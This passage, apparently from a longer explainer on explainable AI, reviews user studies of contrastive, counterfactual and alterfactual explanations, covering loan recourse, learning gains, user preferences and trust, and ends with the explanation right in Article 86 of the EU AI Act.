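These figures are adjusted for how well people did on the first five tasks. People learned significantly more with the predicted foil than with plain-fact explanations (p = 0.02), while plain-fact explanations were not significantly better than no AI. The gap of eight percentage points equals 0.4 of a question on a five-question test, a modest but useful gain after 14 tasks, though nobody checked whether it lasted.

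It is less clear that the foil has to be a good guess at the person's own answer. Predicted foils did better than random ones, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.09), perhaps because even a random exercise suited some of a character's needs. Using the person's actual answer, which should be the perfect foil, did not help more than using the predicted one.

The explanations taught people about exercise rather than how an AI works. The researchers deliberately chose the simulated AI's wrong suggestions, so the explanations for these could not faithfully describe why a model had made them. This may not matter for teaching. The shop could train new staff the same way, by telling them why a message goes to Returns when most beginners would choose Delivery.

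A single contrast can also narrow what people learn. Asking why Alex, rather than somebody else, ate the cake directs attention to differences between people and away from differences between foods. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* describes a study of 340 adults who looked for patterns that predicted an outcome. Participants who committed to a contrast along one dimension were less likely to discover useful patterns along the other. A trainee who only compares Returns with Delivery might likewise never learn how the word "invoice" affects the model's output.

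### Changing an unwelcome decision

Wachter and colleagues proposed counterfactuals for people who want to change a decision. In *Are Contrastive Explanations Useful?*, Forrest, Sripada and colleagues (2021) tested counterfactuals, which they call contrastive explanations, with 300 people. Each person saw three refused loan applications and tried to find the smallest changes that would get a neural network to accept them.

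| Explanation | People | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| One counterfactual (two programs) | 57 | 61% |
| Three counterfactuals (two programs) | 60 | 65% |
| Feature importance, bar chart | 63 | 65% |
| Feature importance, text | 60 | 63% |
| None | 60 | 67% |

None of the differences the researchers tested was significant, and the groups were small. It is still odd that so many people failed when shown a counterfactual, since copying its values would have worked. People without an explanation did well because they already knew that a higher income and a better credit grade help.

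People could use common sense to work out what to change, but the counterfactuals had one advantage in helping them judge how much to change it. People who saw counterfactuals tended to end up closer to the point where the network's decision changed, while people in the other groups made larger changes than they needed to.

VanNostrand and colleagues compared two kinds of counterfactual in a study where 252 people played the role of rejected applicants. One kind gave a single value for each feature, such as an income of $854, and the other gave a range, such as $412 to $1,013. People answered twelve questions about which changes would work, whether a new application would succeed, and which feature had the least room to move. They averaged 9.2 correct answers with ranges and 5.5 with single values.

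This is a very large difference, but ranges contain more information, and people had to apply that information to answer many of the questions. Of the 127 people given ranges, 59 described checking whether the numbers fell inside them. Of the 125 given single values, 45 judged how close an application was to the counterfactual, which can mislead because a nearby application may still fail. The trial had no group without explanations, so it can't show how much either kind helped.

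The counterfactuals showed people what to change but left some wanting to know why. Of the 252 participants, 69 were confused about why the program had chosen the values it did, especially when the change was to ask for a larger loan. One wrote that the explanation was clear, but "WHY those criteria are valid does not make sense".

People don't always want the nearest counterfactual. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot study of 20 people in which their preferred counterfactual matched the nearest one in only 63.8% of cases. People think about the effort a change requires, and two changes that a program measures as the same size can take an afternoon's paperwork in one case and several years' work in the other.

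### When a counterfactual becomes advice

People can easily mistake a counterfactual for a recommended action. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, warn against this because a counterfactual describes the situation people need to reach, but not how to reach it.

Suppose a bank gives applicants one point for each £1,000 of income and five points for each year in their current job, and lends to anyone with at least 60 points. An applicant who earns £35,000 and has been in her job for four years gets 55 points. The bank correctly tells her that she would have got the loan with an income of £40,000. She finds a new job that pays £42,000 and applies again. Her score is now 42, because she has lost the points for her time in the old job.

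The counterfactual was valid, but it changed only the applicant's income, and the way she raised her income changed other features too. Karimi and colleagues propose searching instead for the smallest intervention, by working out how an action would change all the features and then checking the decision. For this applicant, staying in the same job for another year would be enough. But this method requires knowing how the features affect each other.

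Even good advice can go out of date. *A survey of algorithmic recourse* (2020) lists assumptions that such methods usually leave unstated: that the world will keep working the same way, that the model will stay fixed, and that only the applicant's own actions will change anything. While the applicant waits a year, the bank could retrain its model and raise the threshold to 65.

With text, the advice is often too easy to follow. A customer who learns that "My phone came late" would have gone to Delivery can delete two words and send the message again. The delivery team will then look into the delay, but nobody will replace the broken phone. A job applicant who learns that one phrase would have got a CV past a screening program can add the phrase without acquiring the skill.

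### Changes that make no difference

Some people want reassurance that a particular feature didn't matter. A refused applicant may want to know whether the bank would have decided differently if she had been a man. An alterfactual explanation addresses this by changing the input as much as possible while keeping the output the same. Mertes and colleagues introduced the idea in 2022, and Nguyen, Michels and colleagues (2025), in *NOMATTERXAI*, adapted it to text classifiers. In simplified form, they look for

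the x* that maximises d(x, x*), subject to the same label and |f(x) − f(x*)| ≤ 0.05

Here f is the probability of the label. The new text must also stay close to the original context, and each replacement must belong to the same family of meanings as the word it replaces, as "she" and "he" do. The program starts with the words whose deletion affects the probability least. It gets opposites or alternatives from a database or ChatGPT and keeps each replacement that meets the conditions. In tests on four datasets, it found an alterfactual for 68% to 96% of texts.

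For the shop's message, "My laptop came late and broken" is an alterfactual. The classifier has no score for "laptop", so Returns leads by 3 points to 2 instead of 5 to 4, and its probability falls only from 0.727 to 0.705. A plain-fact explanation would include "phone", but the alterfactual shows that replacing it with "laptop" barely changes the probability of Returns.

One example can't support the phrase "no matter what", though. The message "My invoice came late and broken", for instance, goes to Billing. The shop would have to try every item a customer might mention before it could claim that the item never matters.

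Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether alterfactuals help people judge bias. They swapped the gendered words in 500 texts and recorded how often each of three classifiers kept its decision. After exclusions, 120 people saw the results for two of the classifiers and chose the less biased one. They did better than chance for every pair. But each explanation was summarized as a percentage, so people mainly had to see which number was higher, and the trial is not evidence that reading individual alterfactuals helps.

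### What people ask for, like and benefit from

Miller's claim that people want contrastive explanations could mean that they ask contrastive questions, that they like contrastive answers or that contrastive answers help them, and the evidence is different for each.

The case for contrastive explanations is strongest when it rests on the questions people ask. Buçinca and colleagues cite research in which clinicians wanted to know why an AI's suggestion departed from the standard of care, a contrastive question. But most why-questions don't name a foil, as the collection of questions for robots showed, and the argument that they all have a hidden one fails.

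In *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, Ahn and Alikhani (2025) found no general preference for contrastive explanations. They analysed rankings by 698 people, who each read about one of six imaginary decisions and six ways of explaining it. Overall, people preferred the complete explanation, which listed all the causes. They also rated it highest for understanding, usefulness and trust, but found it harder to pick out what was important.

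The exception was the loan refusal, for which people most liked a counterfactual and a comparison with an applicant who had got a loan. This fits the idea that people who want to change a decision need a different explanation from people who are just curious.

The study is weaker evidence against Miller than it may appear, because its two contrastive explanations compared the person with somebody else or with their own past, rather than comparing two possible outcomes for the same person at the same time.

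Winikoff (2026), in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, compared contrastive explanations with full ones, using written scenarios about a pancake-making robot and a rescue drone. The 104 people in the analysis preferred the contrastive explanation in two of the six scenarios and the full one in another two, with no significant preference in the rest. In one scenario, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula, and the contrastive explanation compared this with tossing it, so it left out that the pancake was ready to flip. Winikoff suggests that people disliked explanations that used an alternative they had never considered.

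People who received contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people who received full ones. On a five-point scale, the median ratings were 3.5 against 3.0 for the robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. Neither group's trust differed significantly from that of people who got no explanation. In two scenarios, people who got full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who got none.

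Liking an explanation is also a poor sign that it has helped. In the loan trial by Forrest and colleagues, people who saw three counterfactuals from the researchers' own program rated the explanation 4.27 out of 5 for satisfaction, compared with 3.47 for people who saw only the application, but both groups succeeded 67% of the time. In the exercise trial, how competent people felt was unrelated to how much they learned. People whose own answers became the foil felt less competent than those who saw a predicted foil, but did not learn significantly less.

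Miller's theory therefore has its best support in the evidence on learning, where a contrastive explanation can correct a likely mistake, and little support in the evidence on people's preferences. In the study by Eberle and colleagues, annotators highlighted half as many words when they had a foil, so contrastive explanations can reduce how much people have to read. But a shorter explanation helps only if its foil is the one the reader has in mind.

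### From tables to text

The trials differ in how much they resemble a person reading an explanation of a text model:

| Trial | Purpose or outcome tested | Material |
|---|---|---|
| Röber and colleagues | Prediction and decisions | Table of house features |
| Buçinca and colleagues | Decisions and learning | Written descriptions, which the AI scored as a few features |
| Forrest and colleagues | Changing a decision | Loan table |
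| VanNostrand and colleagues | Changing a decision | Loan table |
| Ahn and Alikhani | Preference | Written scenarios |
| Winikoff | Preference and trust | Written scenarios |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Judging bias | Text classifiers, summarised as percentages |

The advantage of ranges is the hardest result to transfer to text, because words such as "broken" and "late" have no values between them as numbers do. The closest equivalent would be a rule that covers many messages. For example, the shop's classifier sends any message that contains "late" but neither "broken" nor "invoice" to Delivery. A customer could check a new message against that rule much as the loan applicants checked their numbers. But such rules are hard to extract from a large language model, and none of these trials tested them.

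The learning result should transfer more easily, since people read those explanations as prose. It depends on a good guess at the reader's mistake and a correct account of how the two options differ. In the exercise trial, a simple scoring formula supplied that account. A language model could write an equally persuasive but wrong comparison, and a learner would struggle to notice the error.

### What the EU AI Act requires

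Article 86 of the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of high-risk AI systems. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use, but not sorting a shop's messages.

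Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. But in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, so whether someone can already rely on the article in practice depends on which amendments are in force.

The organisation must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". This wording names none of the three types. A bank could describe the main elements by listing the factors that counted most, comparing the refusal with an approval, or stating the income at which it would have lent the money. The article does not expressly require the last, but it would probably be the most useful to an applicant who wants to change the decision.
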